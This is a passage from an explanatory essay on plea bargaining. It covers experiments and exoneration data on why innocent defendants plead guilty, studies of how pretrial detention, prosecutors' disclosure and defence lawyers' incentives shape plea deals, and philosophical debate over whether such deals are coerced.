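If she refuses, she will spend the next 60 days in jail whatever the verdict. A conviction would not keep her there any longer, assuming the court counts the time she has already spent in jail. Even if she were certain of an acquittal, she would get out 60 days sooner by pleading guilty.

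If she were free on bail, going to trial would mean an average of only 6 days in jail (0.2 × 30). She might then refuse the same offer, because a criminal record can lose her a job or a flat. The rule above leaves out these effects of a record, which a jailed defendant has to weigh against the job or flat she may lose by staying in jail.

Defendants describe the choice in similar terms. Euvrard and Leclerc interviewed 23 people who had pleaded guilty. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) reports that some of them recognised that the jail time in a plea deal could be about as long as the wait for a trial. The psychologist Lauren Clatch found in her dissertation research that the chance of conviction and the delay before trial both influence plea decisions, according to FABBS's *2021-2022 Doctoral Awardee*.

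### Experiments with innocent participants

Researchers rarely know for certain who is guilty in a real case, so Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins (2013) arranged for some students to cheat. They told participants that the study was about problem solving and paired each one with an accomplice posing as another student. In half of the sessions, the accomplice asked for help with problems that each of them had to solve alone, and all but two participants gave it. In the other half, the accomplice did not ask. A research assistant then accused every participant of cheating, claiming that the pair had given the same two wrong answers, which would happen by chance less than 4% of the time.

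The assistant offered each student a deal. Students who admitted cheating would lose the course credit they had earned by taking part. Those who refused would go before an academic review board that, the assistant said, usually found 80–90% of students guilty. Students it found guilty would lose the credit, have to take ethics training, and have the matter reported to a faculty adviser. Of the 37 students who had cheated, 33 took the deal (89%), as did 22 of the 39 innocent students (56%).

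The decision rule would predict even more false confessions than this. Under the rule, a student with an 85% chance of losing before the board should take the deal as long as the extra punishment seems at least a fifth as bad as losing the credit. Ethics training and a report to an adviser would probably be that bad for most students, yet 44% of the innocent students refused the deal.

Dervan and Edkins also varied the threatened punishment. Among innocent students, 61% accepted the plea offer when threatened with a semester-long ethics course, and 52% when threatened with three seminars. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant in such a small sample. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that innocent people plead guilty than that a bigger trial penalty makes them more likely to do so.

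Henderson and Levett used a similar design in 2018. *Reject the Offer* reports that 35% of their innocent participants pleaded guilty when they received no advice.

A larger experiment from 2021, which Wilford and colleagues reanalysed in 2024, found a much lower rate. Its 1,121 participants went through computer simulations of a theft and a hit-and-run, in which a flashback showed them whether they were guilty. A simulated defence lawyer told them that their risk of conviction was 20%, 50% or 80%, and that they could plead guilty for 6, 12 or 18 months in jail. The maximum sentence at trial was 24 months. Guilty participants accepted the offer 47.9% of the time and innocent ones 13.7%.

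In this experiment, unlike in the worked case above, guilt did not affect the odds of conviction. Someone who followed the decision rule and expected the maximum sentence if convicted would accept every offer at an 80% risk of conviction, when going to trial means 19.2 months on average. She would refuse every offer at a 20% risk, when the average is 4.8 months. At a 50% risk, she would accept 6 months, refuse 18, and be indifferent to 12. She would accept four or five of the nine combinations, or 44% to 56%. The guilty participants' overall acceptance rate falls in this range, but the innocent participants accepted far less often.

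This reluctance fits earlier work. In *Fairness and the Willingness to Accept Plea Bargain Offers* (2010), Tor, Gazal-Ayal and Garcia found that innocent people are less willing than guilty people to accept plea offers, and that people who are unsure of their own guilt refuse offers as innocent people do. They also found that both guilty and innocent people reject otherwise attractive offers that seem unfair by comparison. In *The Innocence Effect* (2012), Gazal-Ayal and Tor argue that innocent people's reluctance reduces wrongful convictions, even compared with a system without plea bargaining. They think both critics and supporters of plea bargaining have misjudged how innocent defendants behave.

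Burke and colleagues suggest a possible explanation from prospect theory, which describes how people treat gains and losses. A guilty defendant may see a plea offer as a gain because it reduces the punishment she expected, but an innocent defendant sees any punishment as a loss, and people often gamble to avoid a certain loss.

In all these experiments, innocent people refused more often than guilty people. The experiments disagree mainly about how many innocent people accept the deal. Dervan and Edkins's students believed that the accusation was real, whereas Tor and colleagues used a questionnaire and the 2021 experiment used a simulation. People may overestimate how firmly they would insist on their innocence. But Dervan and Edkins's students also faced a higher risk of losing, and the penalty in their deal was much lighter than six months in jail. It isn't clear which of these differences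 matters most.

In the worked case, the innocent defendant refused offers between 12 and 48 months because her odds at trial were better. If innocent people are also reluctant to plead guilty at any given odds, the range of offers that only guilty people accept should be wider. *Extending the Fuzzy-Trace Theory informed model of guilty plea decision making* similarly concludes from experimental results that many guilty people but few innocent people might accept moderate discounts. A large enough discount can still overcome an innocent person's reluctance.

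The share of real guilty pleas that are false also depends on how many innocent people prosecutors charge, so none of these percentages measures it. Wilford and colleagues combined the acceptance rates from the 2021 experiment with different assumptions about how many of the people who receive an offer are guilty, counting as guilty those whom the state could prove guilty at trial. If half are guilty, about 22% of those who accept are innocent. If 80% are guilty, about 7% of those who accept are innocent. If no more than about 22% are guilty, most of those who accept are innocent.

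### Exonerations

Exoneration records cover defendants who faced actual sentences. In 2015 the registry reported that 261 of 1,702 known exonerees, or 15%, had pleaded guilty. *Commonalities in false guilty plea cases* (Redlich, Wilford and colleagues, 2025) put the share at about 25% of nearly 3,300. The increase may reflect the large groups of drug cases added to the registry between those years, since exonerees in drug cases are especially likely to have pleaded guilty, rather than a rise in false pleas.

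In the 2015 figures, 66% of exonerees in drug cases had pleaded guilty, compared with 10% in all other cases. Many of the drug cases came from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The county recorded 71 drug exonerations in less than two years, and all of those defendants had pleaded guilty. Most had faced months in jail before a trial and years more if they lost. Laboratories tested the supposed drugs after the pleas and found no illegal substances. Few other places test drugs after a guilty plea, and the registry thinks doing so nationwide would reveal thousands more false convictions.

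In murder cases, the main threat was execution. Of the 44 exonerees who had pleaded guilty to murder by 2015, 42 had faced charges in states with the death penalty. Among all homicide exonerees, those with lighter sentences were more likely to have pleaded guilty. None of the 115 sentenced to death had pleaded guilty, compared with 17 of the 35 convicted of manslaughter. This fits the decision rule, since a prosecutor has to offer something better than the worst result of a trial. The US Supreme Court held in 1970 that fear of execution does not make a plea involuntary.

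Kerry Max Cook was twice convicted of murder and sentenced to death in Texas before he won the right to a new trial in 1997. In 1999, he pleaded guilty in return for a sentence of time served, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Two months later, DNA tests linked another man to evidence from the victim's clothing, but Cook did not clear his name until 2024.

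A false confession also seems to make a false plea more likely. In the registry's 2015 data, 25% of non-drug exonerees who had falsely confessed also pleaded guilty, compared with 10% of non-drug exonerees overall. This could be because a confession raises the risk of conviction. But *Confession evidence results in more true and false guilty pleas*, a mock-theft experiment with 239 adults, found an effect that the decision rule cannot account for. Participants pleaded guilty more often when the evidence against them was a confession rather than an eyewitness, even though they didn't rate their chance of conviction any higher.

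The most recent annual report, which Levy (2026) quotes in *April 14*, lists 97 exonerations in 2025. That is the lowest figure in any of the registry's annual reports since 2013, though it will rise as more cases come to light. One of the 97 was Patience Frazier, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada after a stillbirth. The prosecution promised to seek probation, but the judge sentenced her to two and a half to eight years in prison. In 2021 another judge threw out the conviction after experts testified that no evidence connected her behaviour to the stillbirth. A plea can therefore be riskier than the decision rule assumes, because a defendant cannot always count on the sentence she bargained for.

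The registry's 25% figure is the share of known exonerees who pleaded guilty, not the share of guilty pleas that are false. Nobody knows how many innocent people remain uncounted. Someone who has pleaded guilty has more trouble getting an appeal or a DNA test, and fewer people believe her. She probably also received a lighter sentence, so she has less reason to spend years fighting it.

Minor cases are almost absent from the registry. Only one of the 147 exonerations it initially listed for 2024 was for a misdemeanor, although misdemeanor convictions result from guilty pleas at least as often as felony convictions do. DNA exonerations are an even narrower sample. The Innocence Project's *Research Resources* page reports that 97% of those exonerees were convicted of sexual assault or murder, and that 11% had pleaded guilty.

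Police scandals provide a sample with less of this bias, because they can clear many people at once, including some who would never have reopened their own cases. Russell Covey studied two such scandals, in Tulia, Texas, and in the Rampart division of the Los Angeles police, and found that 77% of the exonerees who were actually innocent had pleaded guilty, compared with 88% of those who were not. However, corrupt officers were prepared to testify against these defendants, so their chances at trial may have been unusually poor.

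### What detention does to guilty pleas

Researchers can't tell from exonerations what the same people would have done with a better alternative. Comparing jailed defendants with those on bail is not enough either, because judges are more likely to detain people with serious charges or long criminal records. Researchers need cases in which chance determines who waits in jail.

In several American cities, chance influences which judge sets a defendant's bail, and some judges detain many more people than others. Each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so differences in how often those defendants later plead guilty should come from the judges' decisions. Suppose that among defendants who see strict judges, 60% are detained and 52% plead guilty, while among those who see lenient judges, 40% are detained and 50% plead guilty. For every 100 defendants, strict judges would produce 20 more detentions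 and 2 more guilty pleas, so detention would raise the chance of a guilty plea by 10 percentage points for defendants whose release depends on which judge they get.

This comes close to the half of the tracking test that changes only the fallback. But the method assumes that the bail judge affects pleas only through detention, and it gives no estimate for defendants whom all judges would release or all would detain.

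In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) applied the method to more than 420,000 cases in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. They found that detention increased convictions, mainly because it raised the chance of a guilty plea by about 11 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, they argued that detention weakens a defendant's bargaining position.

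Leslie and Pope (2017), in *The Unintended Impact of Pretrial Detention on Case Outcomes*, compared arraignment judges in nearly a million New York City cases. Their main estimate is that detention raised the chance of conviction, whether through a plea or a trial, by 13 percentage points for people charged with felonies.

*Distortion of Justice*, another study of Philadelphia, found that detention made a conviction 13% more likely (a relative increase, so less than 13 percentage points) and lengthened incarceration sentences by 42%. Most of the increase in convictions came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped, but who would have had to wait in jail for that outcome.

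In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017) studied over 380,000 misdemeanor cases in Harris County from 2008 to 2013. Detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty than released defendants with the same bail amount and similar charges, backgrounds and criminal records. Since the two groups could still differ in ways that the records don't capture, the researchers then compared defendants by when their bail hearings fell. Those with hearings shortly before a weekend are slightly more likely to get out, perhaps because their families can raise the money more easily. This comparison also suggested that detention itself causes most of the difference in guilty pleas.

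These studies don't identify which defendants were innocent, and some of the additional pleas must have come from guilty people who would otherwise have escaped conviction. They also don't fully separate the burden of waiting from the chance of losing, because a person in jail may find it harder to find witnesses and prepare a defence. Both effects make her fallback worse, though, and neither changes whether she committed the crime.

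Misdemeanor defendants in Harris County pleaded guilty less often once more of them were released quickly. In 2017 a federal court ordered the county to change its bail practices for misdemeanors, while bail for felonies stayed much the same. Heaton and other researchers used the felony cases to estimate what would have happened without the order. According to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funds research on criminal justice, 13% more misdemeanor defendants got out within 24 hours, and the rate of guilty pleas fell by 15%. New cases against the same people over the next three years fell by 6%, so their release did not lead to more crime. The order did not change the charges or the standard of proof, but it improved defendants' position if they refused a plea offer.

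## How do missing information and weak representation shape plea deals?

The decision rule depends on the defendant's chance of conviction, which she can only estimate, usually with a lawyer's help and often before seeing the evidence. The innocent defendant who faces 60 months after a trial, with a 20% risk of conviction, should refuse any offer above 12 months. If the prosecutor convinces her that the risk is 50%, she will accept up to 30 months. Her right to an acquittal and her true fallback haven't changed, so she could accept as many as 18 extra months because of a mistaken estimate.

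### What prosecutors must disclose

A prosecutor who makes a plea offer has usually read the police reports and knows what similar defendants have accepted. The defendant usually knows whether she committed the crime, but to weigh the offer against a trial, she also needs to know how a jury is likely to see the evidence. An innocent defendant may be worse at guessing this than a guilty one, because she doesn't know what the witnesses saw. Turner and Redlich (2016), in *Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases*, quote a Virginia prosecutor who thought that knowing whether she committed the crime was enough for a defendant to decide how to plead, however strong or weak the case.

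In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant if it is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. Later decisions extended the duty to impeachment evidence, which damages a prosecution witness's credibility, and to evidence that only the police hold.

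These decisions were about trials. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), prosecutors had offered to recommend a lighter sentence for a woman caught with marijuana if she gave up her right to impeachment evidence. She refused, and they withdrew the offer. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose impeachment evidence before a guilty plea. It reasoned that the duty to disclose exists to make trials fair, and that early disclosure could endanger witnesses and would burden prosecutors.

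The Court did not settle whether prosecutors must disclose evidence of innocence before a plea, and lower courts have disagreed. One federal appeals court held that prosecutors need not disclose it. Another suggested that withholding such evidence would probably be unconstitutional, and West Virginia's highest court ruled in 2015 that defendants are entitled to it during plea negotiations.

McConkie (2014), in *Structuring Pre-Plea Criminal Discovery*, notes that federal prosecutors routinely hand over most of what the defence needs, although the law doesn't require them to hand over anything before a plea. In every US state, criminal defendants have narrower rights to discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, than the parties to a civil case, according to Brown, in *Discovery*. The worker with the wage claim could therefore demand more evidence from her employer than someone facing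 prison can demand from the state.

### Open and closed files

Some states go further than the Constitution requires, with open-file rules that make prosecutors show the defence almost everything in their files early in the case. Closed-file rules let prosecutors withhold important evidence until shortly before trial, or altogether.

Turner and Redlich compared North Carolina, where prosecutors' files were open to the defence in felony cases, with neighbouring Virginia, which at the time let prosecutors withhold police reports and witness statements. In 2014 and 2015 they surveyed 192 prosecutors and 445 defence lawyers. The table shows the share who said prosecutors always disclose each type of evidence before a guilty plea.

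| Type of evidence | Prosecutors, North Carolina | Prosecutors, Virginia | Defence lawyers, North Carolina | Defence lawyers, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports | 99% | 44% | 89% | 28% |
| Witness statements | 99% | 35% | 62% | 11% |
| Evidence of innocence in the prosecutor's possession | 97% | 99% | 46% | 35% |
| Impeachment evidence in the prosecutor's possession | 89% | 97% | 18% | 14% |

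Prosecutors and defence lawyers both reported much more disclosure of police reports and witness statements in North Carolina. Nearly all prosecutors in both states said they always disclose evidence of innocence, but most defence lawyers disagreed. Turner and Redlich think the two sides have different ideas of what counts as such evidence. A prosecutor who already believes the defendant is guilty may not recognise that a piece of evidence helps the defence.

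Their hypothetical cases support this explanation. In one, a key eyewitness failed to pick the defendant out of a set of photographs but later identified him in a line-up. About 76% of the North Carolina defence lawyers thought their prosecutors would disclose the failure before a plea, compared with 51% in Virginia. In another, a jailhouse informant blamed a different inmate for the crime, and 59% of the North Carolina lawyers expected disclosure, compared with 35% in Virginia. Prosecutors with open files have to hand over such evidence whether or not they think it helps the defence.

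Open files still have gaps because police officers may not write something down, or may not pass it on until after the plea. A few Virginia defence lawyers described offers that the prosecutor would withdraw if the defence asked for the evidence, though most lawyers in both states said they had not seen prosecutors bargain for such waivers in the past year.

The main objection to open files is that they endanger witnesses. Of the Virginia prosecutors who answered a question about disadvantages, 47% mentioned intimidation or manipulation of witnesses. One described defendants who learned an informant's identity from a recording and killed him. But only 10% of the prosecutors in North Carolina, who had worked with open files for years, gave this answer. The fear seems stronger among prosecutors with less experience of the rule, although the killing shows that it has some basis.

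The lawyers chose whether to take part in the survey, and they reported impressions rather than counts from case files. The survey is decent evidence that open-file rules give defendants more information, but it did not measure whether fewer innocent people plead guilty or whether sentences change. Two other findings indirectly suggest that disclosure matters. Turner and Redlich found that at least 21 of 210 known exonerations after guilty pleas involved a failure to disclose evidence of innocence. *Reducing Unjust Convictions* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2019) cites research by Grunwald showing that defence lawyers in North Carolina and Texas filed more motions to exclude evidence under open-file rules, so at least some of them use what they receive.

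### Do pleas follow the expected result of a trial?

Even a defendant who has seen the whole file may misjudge it. In *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial*, Bibas (2004) argued that lawyers' pay and workloads, missing information and common errors of judgment pull plea deals away from the sentence expected after a conviction at trial, discounted by the chance of an acquittal. He was disputing the view that deals reflect this discounted sentence.

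Some of these influences make deals harsher. Without enough disclosure, Bibas wrote, the parties "bargain blindfolded", and a prosecutor can bluff about a weak case. A high opening figure can also anchor the negotiation. If the prosecutor starts at 40 months, an offer of 25 may look reasonable to a defendant whose expected sentence is 12.

Other influences lead defendants to refuse good offers. An overconfident guilty defendant who puts her risk of conviction at 50% when it is actually 80% will turn down an offer of 40 months, even though her expected sentence at trial is 48 months. Loss aversion can have the same effect, because a prison term agreed in a plea is a certain loss. Bibas thought good lawyers could correct some of these errors but warned that they sometimes overcorrect.

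He also expected bluffing to work especially well on innocent people because he thought they were more averse to risk. The experiments on false pleas give this little support. In the cheating experiment, students could judge their chances before the review board only by what the research assistant told them, yet guilty students took the deal more often than innocent ones.

Bushway, Redlich and Norris (2014), in *An Explicit Test Of Plea Bargaining In The "Shadow Of The Trial"*, tested whether lawyers' judgments fit the model that Bibas criticised. They gave 835 defence lawyers, 378 prosecutors and 372 judges a hypothetical robbery case with 31 folders of facts to open or ignore. The case came in 16 versions, with or without an eyewitness identification, a confession and a DNA match, and with a long or short criminal record for the defendant. Each participant estimated the chance of conviction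 and the sentence after a trial, then gave the lowest acceptable sentence in a plea deal.

On average, participants put the chance of conviction at 64% and the trial sentence at 10.2 years. Multiplying the two for each participant gives an average expected sentence of 6.75 years. The average acceptable plea was 6.11 years, about 90% of the expected sentence.

The fit is looser when the evidence varies. These are the averages for four versions in which the defendant had a short record:

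| Direct evidence | Chance of conviction | Expected sentence | Acceptable plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds | 31% | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Eyewitness | 59% | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| Eyewitness and confession | 72% | 6.0 years | 5.3 years |
| Eyewitness, confession and DNA | 76% | 6.9 years | 5.7 years |

From the first row to the last, the acceptable plea rises by about 0.57 years for each additional year of expected sentence. So defendants facing the strongest cases get shorter sentences than they would on average at trial, while those facing the weakest cases get longer ones. This is bad for innocent people if the evidence against them tends to be weaker.

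Some of this flattening comes from the judges. After correcting for rounding in people's estimates to figures like 50% and 75%, Bushway and colleagues found that a 10% rise in the chance of conviction raised the acceptable plea by about 12% among prosecutors and 8% among defence lawyers, but by only 2% among judges. The judges seemed to take a fixed discount off the trial sentence whatever the evidence, possibly because the trials they see are mostly close cases and they have little practice with very strong or very weak ones.

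The experiment also provides some evidence against overconfidence, at least among professionals with no client. Prosecutors put the chance of conviction at 66% and defence lawyers at 64%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Workers' and employers' estimates in Mexico City's labour court were much further apart.

Bushway and colleagues' results are compatible with most of what Bibas wrote. The lawyers in the study could open every folder, received no fee that depended on the result, and did not have to bargain with anyone. Under those conditions, prosecutors and defence lawyers came fairly close to the model. Bibas wrote about worse conditions, and he gave good reasons to expect distortions there but did not measure their size.

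Data from real cases seem to fit the model less well, but they are harder to interpret because researchers have to estimate what would have happened at trial to people who pleaded guilty. In an earlier study of cases from the 1970s, Bushway and Redlich found that the average plea matched the average expected sentence, but individual pleas often didn't match theirs. The estimated chances of conviction for people who pleaded guilty were sometimes unrelated to important evidence such as confessions. Abrams found that pleas in Cook County, Illinois, were on average harsher than the expected result of a trial.

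Neither side of this debate shows that pleas fully track entitlements. An experiment that varies the evidence changes both the merits of the case and what the defendant can expect at trial, so it can't show which of the two the plea follows. A plea can also fit the model perfectly even when the defendant is innocent and should receive no sentence.

### The lawyer's own interests

A lawyer is supposed to correct a defendant's mistakes but may add new ones, for example when paid a flat fee. The fee is the same however long the case takes, so $1,000 works out at $200 an hour for a guilty plea that takes five hours and $20 an hour for a trial that takes 50. The lawyer therefore has a financial reason to recommend the plea, even to a client who would do better at trial.

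Salaried lawyers don't have this incentive, but they may have too many cases. The median defence lawyer in Bushway and colleagues' sample handled 150 cases a year. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about 13 hours per case, including time in court. A lawyer who can't prepare for many trials needs most clients to plead guilty, and a prosecutor who knows this has less reason to make a generous offer.

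Defence lawyers also deal with the same prosecutors repeatedly. According to earlier research that Turner and Redlich review, prosecutors make it harder for lawyers they dislike or distrust to see the evidence. This gives lawyers a reason to avoid conflict, because if they fight hard for one client, the next may get less information or a worse offer. A good relationship can help clients, since prosecutors may share more with lawyers they trust. Either way, the client's deal depends partly on how the lawyer and prosecutor get along, not only on what the client did.

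### Every fifth murder defendant in Philadelphia

The effect of lawyers on outcomes is hard to measure because clients with more money or easier cases may end up with different lawyers. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by studying murder cases in Philadelphia. From April 1993, a court clerk there assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. The clerk followed the order in a log book, so the two groups should have been similar, and their backgrounds and criminal records mostly were.

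Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Many changed lawyers early on because of conflicts of interest or because they hired their own. By the formal arraignment, when the researchers recorded each defendant's lawyer, public defenders represented 59% of the defendants first assigned to them and 15.5% of the others. The difference in outcomes between the two groups therefore understates the effect of having a public defender.

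Defendants first assigned to a public defender could expect to serve 9.81 years on average, counting those who were acquitted, and the others 10.97 years. The assignment raised the chance of having a public defender by only about 44 percentage points, so the 1.16-year difference has to be divided by 0.44, the same correction as in the studies of strict and lenient bail judges. This gives an estimated reduction of roughly 2.6 years, or about 24% of the time the others could expect to serve.

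Anderson and Heaton's full analysis also puts the reduction in expected time served at 24%. Public defenders lowered the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the chance of a murder conviction by 19%. The life sentence result is more secure because the difference is clear even in the uncorrected figures (19.5% of defendants against 26.2%), while the uncorrected difference in murder convictions is small enough to be due to chance.

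Public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs with investigators, and had some funding of their own for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for that funding. They received $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. In federal cases where the government could have sought the death penalty but did not, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours preparing. Spread over that many hours, $1,333 comes to about $3 an hour. Appointed lawyers could also take any number of cases.

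These fees rewarded lawyers for going to trial rather than for having clients plead guilty, and the plea rates fit that incentive. Only 28% of Philadelphia defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers pleaded guilty, compared with 38% of those first assigned to public defenders. The public defenders' clients still served less time, so a high rate of guilty pleas is not always a sign of bad representation.

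The results come from murder cases in one city with notoriously low fees, so the gap between the two kinds of lawyer is probably smaller in many other places. They cover trials as well as pleas, and don't show how much of the improvement came from better bargaining. But they come close to a tracking test in which only the representative changes, since the two groups of defendants had done the same things on average, and one group served about a quarter less time.

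### Three things a defendant may not know

More disclosure would help an innocent defendant who wrongly believes her risk of conviction is 50%. After seeing the file, she may realise it is 20% and refuse any offer above 12 months.

She may still not know what other people get. If prosecutors in her county usually settle cases like hers for 6 months, she could accept 10 without realising that a better deal was available. She couldn't learn this from her own file. An experienced local lawyer might tell her, but professionals differ a great deal on which pleas are acceptable. In the version of the robbery case with no direct evidence and a short criminal record, the average acceptable plea was 3.3 years, with a standard deviation of 3.2 years. Some of that spread reflects differences between states' sentencing laws. Records of past pleas would help her, but could also mislead her if earlier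 defendants had accepted bad deals.

She will have the most trouble finding out whether her lawyer is any good. Suppose an alibi witness could bring her risk down to 20%, but her lawyer never looks for one. He tells her that the risk is 50%, which is correct if he represents her at trial. An offer of 25 months is then better than her fallback, and it may match what others with a 50% risk have accepted. But it is still more than twice what she should accept with a competent lawyer. She can't learn about the witness from the prosecutor's file, because nobody has interviewed the witness, and she has no second case with a different lawyer to compare. Researchers have had trouble seeing the difference too. When Anderson and Heaton applied older methods that did not use the random assignment, the advantage of having a public defender looked far smaller. Someone who relies on a weak AI delegate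 could have the same difficulty judging it.

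## Is a settlement coerced when the weaker party's alternative is bad?

The worker in the wage example might accept $3,500 for a claim with a merits value of $8,000, because her alternative is a trial worth only $3,000 to her. One observer could say she had no real choice, and another that she chose freely and gained $500. Which view is right matters in law because courts can cancel an agreement made under duress (the legal term for coercion) but usually enforce one that is merely harsh.

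### Three complaints about a deal

The worker could complain that she received less than she was entitled to, that the employer exploited her, or that it coerced her. Any of these complaints can be true without the others.

Suppose an employer owes a worker much more than $4,000, but a payroll error leads them both to believe that the debt is $4,000, and she settles for $3,900. She has received much less than she is entitled to, although nobody threatened her or took advantage of her.

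*Plea Bargaining as Contract* (Scott and Stuntz, 1992) discusses a lone petrol station in the desert that charges $100 a gallon. The owner did not cause the driver's need for petrol, and the driver is better off paying than being stranded. Contract law enforces the sale because duress must come from something the other party did, not from need alone. The price may be exploitative, meaning that it takes unfair advantage of the driver's weak position, but the driver usually has no legal right to a lower one.

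A settlement can also be coerced at a fair price. If the employer threatened to burn down the worker's house unless she settled for $8,000, she would have been coerced even though $8,000 is exactly the merits value of her claim. Gorr (2020) notes in *Toward A Theory of Coercion* that philosophers disagree about whether exploitation is a form of coercion. But the two charges require different evidence, since coercion concerns how the stronger party obtained consent, while exploitation concerns the terms it obtained from the other's weakness.

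### Worse off than what?

The philosopher Robert Nozick set out the standard test in his essay "Coercion" (1969). A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. The test requires a baseline against which to measure "worse" and "better".

In a robbery, the choice of baseline hardly matters. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that the victim expects to keep her money, wants to keep it and has a right to keep it. But suppose an employer that never pays disputed wages without a lawsuit tells a worker to take $3,500 or sue. The proposal is an offer when compared with what she can expect from this employer, because it beats her $3,000 fallback, but a threat to keep withholding her $10,000 when compared with what the employer ought to have done.

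Nozick saw that what usually happens can be a poor baseline for telling offers from threats. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner morally ought to behave. The same baseline also fails in ordinary trade. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet has only made them a less attractive offer.

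In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argued for a baseline that depends on the parties' rights. On his view, a proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave her worse off than she is entitled to be and she has no reasonable choice but to accept. So an employer that offers a 2% pay rise or nothing is not coercing a worker who has no right to a rise, however badly she needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that Wertheimer thought other baselines could be useful for other purposes.

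Anyone using a rights baseline must first specify precisely what each party is entitled to, so the baseline cannot reveal those entitlements. Suppose the employer tells the worker to "take $3,500 or sue". If it sincerely believes that it has paid for all the hours worked, this is hard bargaining, because it may make her prove her claim, and she gets the trial that the law promises her if she refuses. If it knows that it owes the money, the same offer is a threat, because it is using the cost of a trial to keep her wages.

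Some philosophers reject this dependence on rights. *Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) considers a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation. Nozick thought that employers who act within their rights do not coerce such a worker. Zimmerman proposed asking instead whether the employer had actively kept the worker out of a situation she would have preferred. By this test, an employer that bought all the farmland to leave people with no other work might be coercing them, even if every purchase was legal. An employer that hired hungry people without having caused their hunger would at most be exploiting them.

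### The law behind the fallback

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, questioned whether bargaining power and legal rights are as separate as this debate suggests. In "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" (1923), he argued that a factory owner can press workers to accept low wages partly because property law lets him keep them away from his machines and lets other owners keep them away from food. Workers can press him in return because the law lets them withhold their labour. A seemingly private bargain therefore depends on which powers the law has given each side.

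The wage claim fits this description. If the state or a union paid the worker's legal fees, the expected settlement would rise from $6,500 to $8,000, though the employer would owe no more than before. A legislature can therefore bring settlements closer to the merits value without changing anyone's right to wages.

Hale's argument undermines the idea that a fallback is a natural fact for which nobody is responsible. If bad fallbacks come partly from legal rules, someone who defends a settlement as the product of free bargaining also has to defend those rules. Entitlements and fallbacks are still different, since the debt is $10,000 whoever pays the fees.

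### Is a plea bargain like torture?

From the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, courts in continental Europe could convict someone of a serious crime only on the testimony of two eyewitnesses or a confession. Few secret crimes have two eyewitnesses, so courts began to torture suspects into confessing. In *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, Langbein (1978) argues that American courts repeated this history in a milder form. In the 1730s, London's main criminal court held 12 to 20 felony jury trials a day. By 1968, an average felony jury trial in Los Angeles took 7.2 days. Trials had become too elaborate to be the normal way of deciding cases, and prosecutors relied on inducing defendants to give up their right to one.

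The safeguards were similar too. A suspect who confessed under torture had to repeat the confession freely a day or so later, but if he withdrew it, the court could torture him again. An American judge must establish that a guilty plea is voluntary and has some factual basis. Langbein considers this check on voluntariness almost as empty, because the defendant still faces the threat of a longer sentence when he answers.

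Defenders of plea bargaining reply that every prosecution involves coercion, since few defendants want to be in court. Langbein answers that the law lets the state put people on trial against their will but also guarantees them the trial, so pressing a defendant to give it up is different from making her appear. He concedes that torture is worse than plea bargaining and produces less reliable confessions, but he thinks the two differ only in degree. If a defendant had to choose between execution after a trial and a fifty-cent fine for pleading guilty, any reasonable person would give up even the strongest defence.

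Scott and Stuntz draw the opposite conclusion from the size of the gap. They argue that a very lenient offer gives the defendant more than a mildly lenient one, so it seems odd to call it unfair to her. She has a right to make the prosecutor prove the case, the prosecutor has a right to seek the maximum sentence, and each may value the other's right more than their own. If the trial sentence is too long, they argue, the fault is in sentencing policy. They cite Wertheimer's conclusion that plea bargaining puts defendants under psychological pressure but lacks the wrongful threat that duress requires.

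Both sides measure from a baseline of rights, but they disagree about what the defendant is entitled to. Take the offer of 6 months for a guilty plea, against 60 after conviction at trial. If the crime deserves 60 months, a guilty defendant who pleads gets a discount of 54. If it deserves 6, the state is threatening to add 54 months if the defendant insists on a trial. The size of the gap doesn't show which description is right. An innocent defendant deserves neither sentence, so the dispute is over whether she is entitled to an acquittal or only to a fair trial in which she might be convicted.

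### Would innocent people be better off without the option?

*Plea Bargaining as Compromise* (Easterbrook 1992) defends lightly regulated plea bargaining. The negotiators are experienced lawyers who can consider all the evidence, including some that a jury would never hear, so Easterbrook sees no reason why they should separate the guilty from the innocent less well than a trial does. A defendant who dislikes the offer can refuse it, and on his view, taking the option away cannot help a defendant who would have accepted it.

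Scott and Stuntz accept most of this but see a flaw in the process. Guilty defendants lose almost nothing by claiming to be innocent, so prosecutors learn to ignore such claims and offer innocent people the same deals. Scott and Stuntz assume that innocent defendants are more afraid of risk and will accept, although in the experiments on false pleas, innocent people refused more often than guilty ones. In *A Reply*, Scott and Stuntz also reject Easterbrook's confidence that bargains can outperform trials. Both sides bargain based on the verdict they expect, so a settlement reflects the mistakes they expect a court to make.

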